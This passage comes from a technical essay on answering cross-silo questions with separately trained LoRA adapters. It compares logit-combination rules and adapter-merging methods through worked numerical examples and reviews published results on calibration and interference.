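| Logits from B's model | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

On its own, A's model gives `visit_month` a probability of 98%. B's model splits its probability across three options, at 19%, 31% and 51%, and the most likely one, a second AND, would be an error.

Taking the larger logit for each token gives (6, 1.5, 2), and `visit_month` gets a probability of about 97%. Adding the logits gives (7, 1.5, 4) and 95%. Averaging them gives (3.5, 0.75, 2) and only 78%, because B's uncertain prediction reduces A's lead. All three rules choose the right token, and the maximum gives it the highest probability.

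Now suppose B's model is wrongly confident and its logits are (1, 7, 2). This could easily happen because B's adapter learned only from questions about contracts, so the column after AND in its training queries was always a contracts column. The maximum is now (6, 7, 2), which gives `contract_end` about 73%. If the program continues with "June", the query requires a contract that ends in both September and June and returns nobody. Adding or averaging the logits instead would produce a tie between the two columns.

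The maximum can also fail when B's model is no more confident than before. Adding 5 to all of B's original logits makes them (6, 6.5, 7) but leaves B's probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division by the total. Each of B's logits is now at least as high as A's, so the maximum reproduces B's list, and `visit_month` gets about 19%, the same as from B's model alone. Adding or averaging the two models' logits avoids this problem because the extra 5 raises every token equally.

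Ordinary training doesn't constrain this overall level, because the training loss depends only on probabilities. But two adapters on the same base model start at the same level, which probably limits how far apart their levels drift.

The repair is to convert each model's logits into log-probabilities before comparing them. If z is the logit of a token, its log-probability is

log p = z − log(sum of e^z over all tokens)

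Adding 5 to every logit also adds 5 to the second term, so the shift disappears. The table gives the probability of the correct token, `visit_month`, under each rule.

| B's logits | Maximum | Sum | Average | Maximum of log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.5, 2), undecided | 97% | 95% | 78% | 55% |
| (1, 7, 2), wrongly confident | 27% | 49% | 45% | 49% |
| (6, 6.5, 7), undecided but shifted | 19% | 95% | 78% | 55% |

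The repaired rule gives 55% whether or not someone adds the 5. That is well below the 97% from raw logits, because normalising makes even an undecided model's probabilities add up to 100%. B's model puts 51% on AND, which makes AND a serious competitor. With a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, an undecided model can spread its probability more thinly, so the drop should usually be smaller.

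Normalising puts the two models on a common scale but can't show which of them is right, so a confidently wrong model can still win. In the second row, B's model gives `contract_end` 99% and A's gives `visit_month` 98%, so the wrong token wins by one percentage point. The 2024 paper describes its rule as comparing "logit probabilities", so it is unclear whether the experiments normalised the scores.

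More silos make the choice harder. Suppose a user can read ten silos and nine of the models are as undecided as B's. Summing gives `visit_month` 15 and AND 20, so AND gets 99%, because nine weak preferences for a common word outweigh one strong preference for the right one. Alabdulkareem and colleagues warn that summing may cause trouble as the number of adapters grows, and this is one way it could. Taking the maximum still gives `visit_month` 97%, but a single wrongly confident model is enough to change that result. If each idle model were wrongly confident 5% of the time, independently of the rest, at least one of the nine would be wrongly confident 37% of the time.

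### Dominance within an answer and over all of it

In a good answer, different silos' models decide different words. B's model decides `contract_end`, both models can supply AND, and A's model decides `visit_month`. No model has to handle the whole question, as long as the right one is confident when its part comes up.

If one silo dominates the entire answer, the answer omits something. After `contract_end = 'September'`, the program can either write AND or end the query. In B's training data, a query ended once it contained every condition about contracts, and B's adapter never learned to handle a condition about visits. B's model may therefore give a high logit, say 6, to the marker that ends the query. If A's model gives AND only a 3, taking the maximum ends the query with a probability of about 95%. The database then returns both Hale and Okafor, since both visited Delmar. The query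 is valid SQL, and every word in it came from a model whose confidence about contracts was justified.

The handover also requires A's model to perform well on text unlike its training data. When its turn comes, the query contains `contract_end`, a column A's adapter has never seen. Xiong and colleagues analysed this kind of problem for systems that choose one expert model per token. Suppose that after every beginning of an answer, some expert's next token falls short of the best possible continuation by at most Δ. Then choosing that expert each time produces an answer of T tokens that falls short by at most TΔ.

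The requirement is strict because it covers every beginning of an answer, including bad ones. Xiong and colleagues prove that having a good expert only for the beginnings that lead to good answers isn't enough. Even when the right sequence of choices exists, a system that learns only from the values of tokens along good answers isn't guaranteed to find it. They respond by training another model to correct the experts' logits. A system forbidden to train on combinations of silos can't adopt this approach directly.

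### Words that belong to several silos

Real silos share most of their vocabulary. If both databases call their date column `month`, a high logit for `month` doesn't indicate which silo's column it refers to. Both models may give the word a high logit, each based on a different column, and the program can then attach June to the contract instead of the visit. This can happen without either model being uncertain at any point.

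Alabdulkareem and colleagues reduce the problem by giving database columns unique names and simplifying the links between tables before training. They suggest converting the finished queries back to the original layout. To check that the models weren't just guessing likely names from the question, they tested arbitrary names, replacing columns such as `location` with animals such as `alpaca`. Renaming works for databases because someone controls the column names, but nobody can give ordinary words like "supplier" or "March" a different spelling in each silo's documents.

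In their 2025 paper, the researchers tried to identify which of three silos, or which combination, a text came from by comparing its loss under different sets of adapters. Without further training, this method was right 60% of the time for SQL and 14% for fan fiction about Harry Potter, Marvel and DC Comics. A classifier trained on the same losses raised the figures to 97% and 75%, but it almost never recognised stories that combined all three fictional worlds. The researchers suggest that the SQL was easier because it contained key terms unique to one silo, while 128 tokens of fan fiction were often ambiguous.

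### Whether silo models are unsure outside their silo

The dominance observation holds only if B's model is unsure about travel, not merely wrong. The 2025 paper comes close to testing this. For each passage, Alabdulkareem and colleagues divided the perplexity under a silo's adapter by the perplexity under the base model. This ratio separated the silo's own text from other silos' text almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.98 on SQL and 1.00 on fan fiction.

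But perplexity depends only on the probability a model gives to the token that comes next. That probability can be low because the model spreads its probability over many tokens or because it puts most of it on a different token. So the result shows that the other adapters are irrelevant, but not that they are uncertain. Testing for uncertainty requires a measure such as entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly across tokens.

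A model's perplexity can rise while its entropy falls. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on 2,000 short passages until the training loss was almost zero, then tested them on unseen text. Llama 3.1 8B's predictions became much worse, with perplexity rising from 13 to 103. Yet its entropy fell from 3.47 to 1.46, and the average probability of its first choice rose from 48% to 74%. In one passage, the model gave "United" a 93% probability after "Manchester", although neither word was in the training passages. Training on the same passages in a different order produced noticeably different predictions, so this kind of confidence can be partly an accident of training. The experiment changed all of each model's weights and was more extreme than most fine-tuning, but a company that wants an adapter to memorise a small silo exactly may train it in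 a similar way.

Research on calibration measures the problem more directly. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, the answers it gives a probability of 80% should be right 80% of the time. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model answers 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, the error is 20 percentage points.

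*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) took an ordinary LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on elementary science questions from OpenBookQA, and tested it on college physics. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trained an ordinary LoRA adapter for Llama3-8B on school science questions from ARC-Easy and tested it on everyday knowledge questions from CommonsenseQA. The last column is the accuracy plus the error, which equals the average confidence if the whole error is overconfidence.

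| Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | OpenBookQA | 88% | 9.8 | 98% |
| OpenBookQA | College physics | 42% | 38.4 | 81% |
| ARC-Easy | ARC-Easy | 93% | 6.5 | 99% |
| ARC-Easy | CommonsenseQA | 72% | 25.4 | 97% |

On this reading, confidence drops much less than accuracy outside the training data. In physics, confidence fell by 17 points while accuracy fell by 46, and on CommonsenseQA confidence hardly fell at all. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) also reports significant overconfidence in standard adapters under severe shifts in subject.

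The comparison with silos is imperfect because a base model already knows some physics and multiple-choice questions restrict it to a few options. Composition also only needs the right silo's model to be more confident than the others, so B's model does no harm at 81% confidence if A's is at 98%. However, an average of 81% can include many answers close to 100%, and each of those could override the right silo.

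Longer training seems to make overconfidence worse. Xie and colleagues found that calibration error reached its lowest point early in fine-tuning and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. Alabdulkareem and colleagues trained their adapters to nearly 100% accuracy on validation questions. Stopping earlier might make the adapters less overconfident, but a silo adapter has to recall exact names and dates, and it may learn these last.

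Overconfidence also depends on the starting model and the training data. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, raised calibration error by an average of 13 points across six pairs of models. An adapter added to a chat model may therefore inherit overconfidence. However, *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that overconfidence comes mainly from training on material a model has already learned, and that new knowledge improves calibration. Private records should mostly be new to the base model, although it has already learned the ordinary language around them.

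The most encouraging evidence comes from *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026), in which Zheng, Li and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each document. When a document was in the prompt, the first token of the answer had clearly lower entropy for questions about that document than for general questions. They trained each adapter to imitate the base model's probabilities with the document present, and they argue that the adapters inherit this difference. Their system switches an adapter off when the entropy is too high. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B scored 85% without an adapter, 72% with an irrelevant one always active and 79% with the switch, so using entropy to switch adapters off recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

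*LoRA on the Go* (2025) also found that adapters produce larger outputs for inputs related to their own training tasks. It measured these outputs inside the network, and their size does not necessarily match the model's confidence in the next token. Other systems avoid this issue by comparing the question with each silo's contents.

### Making confidence more reliable

The simplest correction is to divide a model's logits by a constant called the temperature. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. In the three-token example, B's model is confident in the wrong token, and dividing its logits by 2 lowers that token's probability from 99% to 88%. With A's model unchanged, taking the maximum of log-probabilities then gives `visit_month` 51% and `contract_end` 46%, so the right token narrowly ranks first.

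A company would normally choose the temperature using held-out questions from the same silo, but the harmful confidence appears on other silos' questions. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) found that a fixed rescaling worked well on familiar data and under small shifts, but no longer fit under severe ones. Tuning B's temperature on travel questions would require access to both silos, although public text might substitute. Temperature also can't change the order of a model's choices, which *Beyond Temperature* (2026) concludes is changed by training to near-zero loss. In that study, an adapter covering the whole network had an entropy of 0.73, compared with 1.22 for one confined to the last layers, at the same training loss.

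Changing the training works better. Xie and colleagues kept a copy of the model from early in fine-tuning and penalised later versions for straying from its probabilities and from the way it grouped examples. This halved the calibration error on CommonsenseQA, from 25.4 to 12.5, without reducing accuracy there. The sparse Bayesian method tested on physics randomly switches parts of the adapter on and off and averages ten runs, which cut the error from 38.4 to 15.5. Both methods still leave an error of more than 12 points. Neither study combined adapters, so it is unknown how much a composed model's answers would improve with better calibration.

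### Silos that contradict each other on purpose

Even perfect calibration would not help when an organisation deliberately stores contradictory information in two silos. Some do this to protect a secret, putting a false version in the less restricted silo, which Alabdulkareem and colleagues call "security through contradiction". Suppose the company has secretly decided to end Norvik's contract on 15 February. It records the real date in silo C and leaves 31 March in silo B so that nobody warns the supplier. The manager, who can't read C, gets the March date, as the company intends.

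The chief auditor can read all three silos and should get the real date. B's model is confident about March and C's about February, and each prediction matches the records that model was trained on. If B's model gives March a logit of 6, C's gives February a 5, and each gives the other month 0, taking the higher logit for each month gives March a 73% chance. Because the program chooses each token separately, it might combine the day from one silo with the month from the other and write "15 March", a date that appears in neither.

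Alabdulkareem and colleagues suggest that giving more weight to more confidential silos could solve this, but they don't test the idea. Adding 2 to all of C's logits would reverse the odds and give February 73%, but it would also raise C's logits for every other token, including those C's model has no information about. The same shift let an undecided B override A in the three-token example. Multiplying C's logits instead would increase confidence in C's wrong predictions as well as its correct ones. The extra weight should apply only where the silos contradict each other, but a rule based only on logits can't distinguish a deliberate contradiction from an ordinary error.

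## Merging weights and activations

The examples so far combined the silo models at the last step by comparing their logits for the next token. That requires a full run of the model for each silo the user is allowed to read. A system can also combine the adapters earlier, by merging their weights into a single adapter or by pooling their outputs at each layer. The large base model then runs only once per token. But researchers developed most merging rules for another purpose, and these rules do badly on silos.

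### What ordinary merging is for

Ordinary merging starts with a model that can already do the job to some extent. For example, a developer might have two adapters for the same chat model, one that improves arithmetic and one that improves programming, and want a single model with both improvements. The skills overlap, and the merged model can still use the abilities the chat model already had. *Position* (Chen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) traces the popularity of averaging to the finding that fine-tuned models stay in the same low-loss region as the model they started from, so a point between two of them is often a decent model too.

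The developer usually has sample questions as well. LoraHub, a 2023 method, adds several adapters together, each with its own weight, and chooses the weights by trying different values on examples of the new task. Chen and colleagues point out that many methods need such examples, which makes it hard to tell how much of their success comes from the adapters.

Merging can reduce accuracy even under these conditions. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) combined four adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A naive merge reduced accuracy on school arithmetic from 71% to 60% and on programming problems from 63% to 45%. A more careful rule called TIES kept the arithmetic score within a standard error of the unmerged model's. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) cautions that methods that tune the merge face several challenges with the mixed collections of adapters people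 publish.

Matching the unmerged model is a respectable result for arithmetic, but it would be a complete failure for silos because the base model has no information about Ruiz or Norvik. Alabdulkareem and colleagues stress that LoraHub aims to add a few percent to already good performance, whereas on silo questions the model starts near zero and no adapter can answer a cross-silo question alone. The silos are also unrelated, so A's adapter can't make up for damage to B's.

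Tuning isn't available either, because it would require sample questions that span travel and contracts, and a separate set of weights for every combination of silos. Alabdulkareem and colleagues therefore left out the tuning stage when they tested LoraHub, so their poor results apply to only half of the method.

### Eight rules on one small example

Call the travel adapter's two thin LoRA matrices B₁ and A₁, and the contracts adapter's B₂ and A₂. Suppose a layer takes in two numbers and puts out two. The first input is 1 when the text is about travel, and the second is 1 when it is about contracts. The first output pushes the answer towards the dates of visits, and the second towards the dates in contracts. Both adapters have rank 1:

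- travel: A₁ = (1, 0), and B₁ is the column (3, 0)
- contracts: A₂ = (0, 1), and B₂ is the column (0, 2)

The input is a question about contracts, x = (0, 1). On its own, the contracts adapter would add (0, 2) to the layer's output, and the travel adapter would add nothing. The table shows what each rule adds.

| Rule | Formula for two adapters | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)x | (0, 1) |
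| LoraHub without tuning | (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂)x | (3, 2) |
| PEM addition | B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x | (0, 2) |
| Concatenation | [B₁ B₂] times [A₁ above A₂], times x | (0, 2) |
| TIES | Mean of the large entries that share the winning sign, times x | (0, 2) |
| DARE, dropping half | ½(D₁ + D₂)x, where D is BA with random entries zeroed and the rest doubled | (0, 0) or (0, 2) |
| SVD merging to rank 1 | Closest rank-1 matrix to ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂), times x | (0, 0) |
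| Maximum Difference | For each output number, whichever of B₁A₁x and B₂A₂x is larger in size | (0, 2) |

Weight averaging dilutes. It halves the contracts adapter's correction here, and with ten silos it would leave a tenth.

LoraHub's sum goes wrong because it adds the thin matrices before multiplying them:

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms are not part of either adapter. In B₁A₂, the contracts adapter's signal for a contract question triggers the travel adapter's output. The result (3, 2) pushes harder towards the dates of visits than towards the dates in contracts, so the manager might get the answer "Hale". Ten adapters produce 10 wanted terms and 90 unwanted ones. The unwanted terms are also arbitrary, because multiplying both B₂ and A₂ by −1 leaves the contracts adapter unchanged but reverses the sign of both cross terms.

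Averaging the thin matrices doesn't help. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) works out the case where the adapters have weights λ and 1 − λ. The coefficients of the wanted terms shrink to λ² and (1 − λ)², and each cross term has a coefficient of λ(1 − λ). With equal weights, each of the four terms has a coefficient of 1/4.

Parameter-efficient module (PEM) addition runs each adapter separately and adds the outputs. Concatenation puts the B matrices side by side and stacks the A matrices, so their product is B₁A₁ + B₂A₂, with no cross terms. If PEM addition adds the outputs at each adapted matrix, the two methods compute the same function. Yet Alabdulkareem and colleagues found that concatenation performed significantly worse. They may have added the outputs after a nonlinear step, since they describe PEM addition as working "at the attention-layer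 level", or their software may have scaled the concatenated adapter differently.

TIES merges adapters entry by entry. It sets the smallest entries of each adapter to zero, picks the sign with the larger total magnitude at each position, and averages only the entries with that sign. TIES does well on the tidy example because it has no conflicts. Where one adapter has 4 and the other has −2 in the same position, TIES keeps the 4 and discards the −2, even if getting a supplier's contract date right depended on the −2.

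DARE zeroes each entry of the update with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p, which preserves the update on average. This is reasonable if a skill is spread redundantly over many weights, but a single fact may not be stored that way.

SVD merging averages the adapters, uses the singular value decomposition to split the averaged matrix into separate directions ordered by strength, and keeps only the strongest. In the example, the average has strength 1.5 in the travel direction and 1 in the contracts direction, so keeping one direction removes the contracts silo's contribution entirely. Ten rank-8 adapters can have 80 directions between them, but a merged adapter of rank 8 keeps only eight. Keeping all 80 would just reproduce the average.

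### Adapters that write to the same numbers

Real adapters are less neatly separated. Suppose that, for a question about both travel and contracts, the travel adapter's response is (4, −1, 0) and the contracts adapter's is (−2, 3, 1). Adding the responses gives (2, 2, 1), and averaging them gives (1, 1, 0.5). In both cases, the responses partly cancel each other.

Alabdulkareem and colleagues designed Maximum Difference to avoid this. At each attention layer, the program starts with a row of zeros and evaluates the adapters one at a time. Whenever an adapter's number is larger in absolute value than the number already in that place, the program replaces the old number with the new one, keeping the new number's sign. Here the result is (4, 3, 1), so nothing cancels. On the text-to-SQL test, Maximum Difference did better than LoraHub and PEM addition but worse than combining the logits.

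The rule assumes that the relevant adapter responds most strongly. *LoRA on the Go* gives this some support, since it found that adapters produce larger outputs for inputs related to their own tasks. But an adapter may also respond strongly because it trained for longer, and the rule could then favor it on questions about any silo. Neither adapter would produce (4, 3, 1) by itself, so the next layer receives a combination it was not trained on.

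Adding and averaging also scale the updates wrongly, and no multiplier fixes this. Suppose each of N adapters has learned an update c + u, where c is common to all of them, such as answering in SQL, and u is specific to its silo. Adding the updates gives N times c plus every u at full strength, while averaging gives c once plus every u at 1/N strength. The system needs c once and every u at full strength, but a multiplier scales both by the same factor.

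Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed the overshoot in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*. They trained one adapter per research paper, then retrieved and merged the three that seemed most relevant to a question. Performance collapsed with plain concatenation, but dividing each thin matrix by √N, which turns the sum into an exact average, recovered most of the loss. TIES was the most robust rule, while DARE performed poorly, perhaps because random dropping discards stored facts.

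They averaged the thin matrices, so their merge included all the cross terms, yet it was a strong baseline. Cross terms may therefore matter less in large models than the small example suggests. However, *LoRI* (2025) found that concatenation reduced interference between tasks more than multiplying summed matrices did.

### Merging adapters that store documents

Most merging research concerns skills, but Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) tested stored knowledge in *Where Should a Document Live*. They trained a separate adapter for Qwen3-8B on each document, using documents the model had not seen, and merged the adapters for the passages that a search engine retrieved. The table gives their scores with no document, with the right document's adapter alone, and with the adapters for the top five passages averaged. Several passages can come from one document, so the number of adapters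 varies. The last column gives the share of the single adapter's gain that remained after averaging.

| Test | No document | Right adapter alone | Merged | Adapters merged, on average | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records, multiple choice | 37.5 | 75.3 | 51.2 | 2.5 | 36% |
| Stories and articles, multiple choice | 43.6 | 73.7 | 56.0 | 2.2 | 41% |
| Calculations from earnings reports | 2.9 | 49.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5% |
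| Technical support | 21.1 | 74.3 | 21.7 | 4.9 | 1% |

Performance on multiple-choice questions seems to drop less after merging, but those tests also merged about half as many adapters. Some of the loss comes from the search engine, since even the single top-ranked adapter scored only 34.5 on the earnings reports. Adding the adapters for two more passages lowered the score to 4.9. In the same comparison, one adapter trained on all the documents together scored 13.0, which is poor but more than twice as high as 4.9.

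The four merging rules, averaging, concatenation, TIES and DARE, scored within about a point of each other on every test, and larger adapters didn't help. Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that the failure lies in composing independently trained adapters at all. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since they tried only four rules and acknowledge that better routing or merging might do more. That conclusion also conflicts with the advantage that Back and colleagues found for TIES. But Back and colleagues saw the same decline when they removed the search engine and merged only the correct adapters, with answers best for one adapter and steadily worse up to five.

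Rakotonirina and colleagues asked questions that each concerned a single document, so the merged model only had to avoid interference from the other adapters. The manager's question is harder because answering it requires both adapters.

Another method, which stores documents as "cartridges", did work when several were combined. A cartridge is a trained block of the internal data that a model normally computes while reading a document, and the system puts several of these blocks in front of the question. On the patient records, the score rose from 71 with one retrieved passage to 83 with ten. This result relied on a mixed training scheme, however, and training one silo's cartridge alongside another's would break the separation between silos.

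### Activate, Merge and Union

Jayaraman and colleagues compared three ways to serve users with several silos:

- Activate switches on all the permitted adapters and averages their activations while the model runs.
- Merge combines the adapters in advance for each permission set. After trying TIES and DARE, they chose an SVD-based method for its better performance and stability.
- Union trains a new adapter on the pooled records of each permission set.

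Users in this test could read two silos. The table shows the utility gap, which is how much higher the system's exact-match accuracy was with the right silos active than with others.

| Dataset | Model | Activate | Merge | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| SimpleQA | Mistral-7B | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.62 |
| WMDP | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| GPQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
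| RCV1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The gap on SimpleQA was about 0.50 with one silo active. With two active, the low-compute methods produced a gap of 0.18 to 0.27, roughly half as large or less. Results were worst on the Reuters articles in RCV1, where the gap almost disappeared.

Beyond two silos, Activate suffered what Jayaraman and colleagues call "catastrophic performance degradation". Merge declined more slowly and soon overtook it, while Union kept its gap even beyond four silos. They conclude that merging adapters is more robust than merging activations. But if Activate averages the adapters' outputs at each adapted matrix, it is the same as averaging their weights, because

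½(B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x) = ½(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)x

In that case, the comparison is between plain averaging and the SVD-based rule, and doesn't show that combining adapters' weights is better than combining their activations.

Union's accuracy requires more training. SimpleQA's ten silos form 45 pairs, and each silo belongs to nine of them. Training an adapter for every pair therefore means processing each record nine times as often as training one adapter per silo. Training one for every group of three means processing each record 36 times as often. Like any model trained for a whole permission set, Union also needs joint access to the silos.

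Union's scores provide little evidence about the manager's question. Like the single-silo gap, a gap of 0.59 can only come from questions the adapters saw in training, and each question belonged to one subject. The experiment measures how well a combined system remembers two silos, but doesn't test whether the system can connect information across them.

The membership attacks suggest that merging destroys less information than the accuracy results imply. On RCV1 with Llama, the simple loss attack still distinguished the active silos' records from others with an AUC of 0.96 under Activate and 0.90 under Merge, although the accuracy gap had almost vanished. The merged adapters evidently still made the permitted silos' text more predictable, but no longer enough to produce exact answers. Part of that effect may come from learning the subject rather than memorizing the records.

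### Merging by direction

In *PermDoRA* (June 2026), Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues tested whether a more geometrical rule would reduce the interference. The rule treats each update as an arrow with a length and a direction. Plain averaging lets longer arrows dominate, so the rule scales every arrow to length 1, averages the directions, and then restores a typical length.

In the small example, the travel update has length 3 and the contracts update has length 2. Plain averaging gives them strengths of 1.5 and 1. Averaging by direction, with the mean length of 2.5, gives each a strength of about 1.77, so the contracts silo is no longer at a disadvantage and both silos keep more strength than under plain averaging. The paper's text averages the lengths, although its printed formula adds them. Both methods then use an SVD to compress the result into an adapter.

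The researchers merged adapters for two or three SimpleQA subjects. The two rules scored almost exactly the same:

| Model | Silos | Plain averaging | Merging by direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0.532% | 0.532% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 0.527% | 0.525% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 1.236% | 1.227% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 1.234% | 1.222% |

They conclude that the geometry of the weights isn't the main cause of interference. But an accuracy of 0.5% is no better than the 0.7% that Llama scored without any silo's adapter, and comparing two rules that both fail completely can't show whether one is better.

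It is also unclear whether merging caused the failure. The paper gives two very different figures for what a single SimpleQA adapter adds, and if the merging test used the adapters that added only about one percentage point, they contained little knowledge that merging could remove. Held-out SimpleQA questions are also a poor test, because they cover separate facts that a model wouldn't learn from the other questions. A fair comparison would use questions that each adapter could answer alone.

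A second measurement avoids this floor. The researchers ran each adapter separately, averaged the logits, and compared the resulting probabilities with those of the merged model. With two silos, the KL divergence was 3.57 for plain averaging and 3.58 for merging by direction. With three, it was 3.95 and 3.97. If these figures are in natural-log units, a divergence of 3.57 means that the probabilities typically differed by a factor of about 35. Both merged models behaved very differently from their separate adapters, and merging by direction was no closer than plain averaging. These divergences are better evidence for the paper's conclusion than the accuracy scores.

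The paper's explanation is less convincing. It attributes the tie to update directions being "nearly collinear", meaning that they point almost the same way. The paper measures this with the cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Its averages are 0.147 for Llama and 0.097 for Mistral, or angles of about 82 and 84 degrees, so the adapters' updates are close to perpendicular.

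Two updates of equal length would merge in the same direction under both rules, whatever the angle between them, which could explain a tie. But the paper describes the lengths as generally unequal.

### Where the interference comes from

If nearly perpendicular adapters still interfere, keeping them apart in the weights isn't enough. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, using adapters that each represent a concept, such as an object or a style. Their method makes the adapters' outputs exactly perpendicular when combined, but the concepts still didn't separate as earlier work had predicted.

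One simple explanation is that the steps between layers are nonlinear. Suppose an internal unit switches on only when its input is above zero. The base model gives it −3, and each adapter adds 2. With either adapter alone, the input is −1 and the unit stays off, but with both, the input is 1 and the unit switches on. Later layers then process a signal that was absent from both training runs. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) locates the conflict in the internal representations of the model's last layers.

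This would make the damage hard to predict from the adapters' files or subjects. *Mostly Reading* (2026) merged 200 pairs of document adapters with TIES and found that the change in accuracy was not correlated with the distance between the documents' meanings or between the adapters' weights. Pairs from the same domain lost 2.6 points, compared with 0.5 for pairs from different domains. That is mildly encouraging for unrelated silos, but the losses were small, and only two adapters were merged at a time.

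Some apparent interference comes from a defective adapter. In *Audit Before You Merge*, the loss on arithmetic rose from 10.5 points to 21.7 when the four-way merge included one. A company should therefore test each silo's adapter alone before blaming the merge.

Work on image generators suggests that better merging can't fix some failures. *MORE* (2026) combines adapters that each depict a particular subject, and distinguishes two kinds of failure. Crosstalk occurs when one adapter's weights disturb another's, and a better merge can reduce it. "Coexistence collapse" occurs because every part of the image passes through the same weights and so receives both subjects' features. No change to the shared weights can fix this, and *MORE* treats it as a problem of choosing which parts of the image each adapter should affect.

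Merging causes less trouble with text because an adapter's response depends on its input. In the small example, the travel adapter added nothing to a question about contracts. But the manager's question mentions both visits and contracts, so both adapters may respond at every word of the answer. The query needs B's knowledge for `contract_end` and A's for `visit_month`, and a merged adapter has no way to reduce one silo's influence separately from one word to the next.

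## Combining the silo models' predictions

If the silo models stay separate until each has scored the next token, the mix of silos can change from word to word. Logit composition, which Alabdulkareem and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this with a very simple rule. For the manager, who may read travel and contracts, it works as follows:

1. The system gives the question to two models, the base model with A's adapter and the base model with B's.
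2. Each model runs in full and returns a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
3. For each token, the system keeps the higher of the two logits.
4. The system picks the next token from the combined list, for example the one with the highest score.
5. It adds that token to the text both models are working from and goes back to step 2, until the chosen token is the marker that ends the answer.

For a permission set T, the combined logit of a token t is

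z_T(t) = the largest z_i(t) among the silos i in T

The scores can be compared because both models have the same base and therefore the same vocabulary, so A's score for "Ruiz" and B's score for "Ruiz" refer to the same thing. Numbers inside the network have no such fixed meaning, and following the strongest signal there worked less well. In informal tests by Alabdulkareem and colleagues, using only the adapter with the strongest response at each attention layer was about 50% less effective than PEM addition, which adds the adapters' outputs. Taking the larger value at each position did equally poorly, probably because it discards strong negative responses. Maximum Difference, which keeps them, did better.

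Logit composition requires one full run of the model per silo for every token. A 60-token query takes 120 runs for the manager and 180 for the chief auditor, compared with 60 for a merged adapter. Memory use grows more slowly than the number of runs because all the runs can share one copy of the base model. A graphics processor can also do several runs at once. The experiments fitted on a single 24-gigabyte card. But for a user with access to fifty silos, fifty runs per token would be hard to justify when most of the silos are irrelevant to the question.

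It is not entirely clear which rule produced the published results. The 2024 paper defines logit composition as taking the maximum and reports that summing the logits instead makes little difference. A poster by Alabdulkareem and colleagues calls the method "BestLogit" and describes it as a sum.

### A test with three databases

Alabdulkareem and colleagues built three databases on unrelated subjects, each with two or three tables, and treated each database as a silo. One holds a school's teachers and classes, and another holds shops and their stock. The databases share a few columns, such as people's names, so that a query can link them. The researchers then generated questions about each silo, each pair of silos, and all three together.

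A context-free grammar, a set of rules for assembling sentences from parts, generated each question together with its SQL query. It produced 100,000 pairs for each silo and each combination of silos. One cross-silo question asks for the names of managers located in Texas and of teachers under 86 who taught certain subjects with grades above 89. The correct query has a condition on the shop's location, then conditions on the teacher's age, the subject and the grade.

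The model writes only the conditions after WHERE in the query, and a program assembles the rest. The model therefore has to produce column names from both databases in one list, but it doesn't have to link the databases. This makes the test fairly close to the idealised case in which silos take turns, and success on it may not carry over to questions that require reasoning from one silo's facts to another's.

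The researchers trained one adapter per silo on Llama-2-7B. For comparison, they also trained two insecure models, a joint baseline on all three silos' questions and another model on those questions plus the cross-silo ones. The joint baseline's training data includes every column name but no queries that mix silos, so it has the same gap as the composed model's training data.

Two further test sets made the task harder. The first had 300 pairs per silo or combination, with questions rephrased by ChatGPT. The models had trained only on the grammar's wording, so this set also tested them on unfamiliar phrasing. The second, the obfuscated set, replaced the column names with animal names.

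### How the test scores a query

The researchers used two scores. For exact accuracy, they ran the generated query on the database and counted it as correct only if it returned the same result as the reference query. Every reference query returns at least one record, so a model can't get credit for a query whose conditions no record meets.

Normalised tree edit distance gives partial credit. The program turns the conditions into a tree, counts the smallest number of edits that would change the generated tree into the correct one, and divides by the number of nodes in the correct tree. An edit inserts, deletes or relabels a node. Suppose the correct conditions are

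`contract_end = 'September' AND visit_month = 'June'`

and that every column, value and operator is a node. AND is at the top, with two equals signs below it, and each equals sign has a column and a value below it, for a total of seven nodes.

| Generated conditions | Edits needed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| `contract_end = 'September' AND visit_month = 'June'` | 0 | 0 |
| `contract_end = 'September' AND contract_end = 'June'` | 1 | 1/7 = 0.14 |
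| `contract_end = 'September'` | 4 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Nothing | 7 | 1 |

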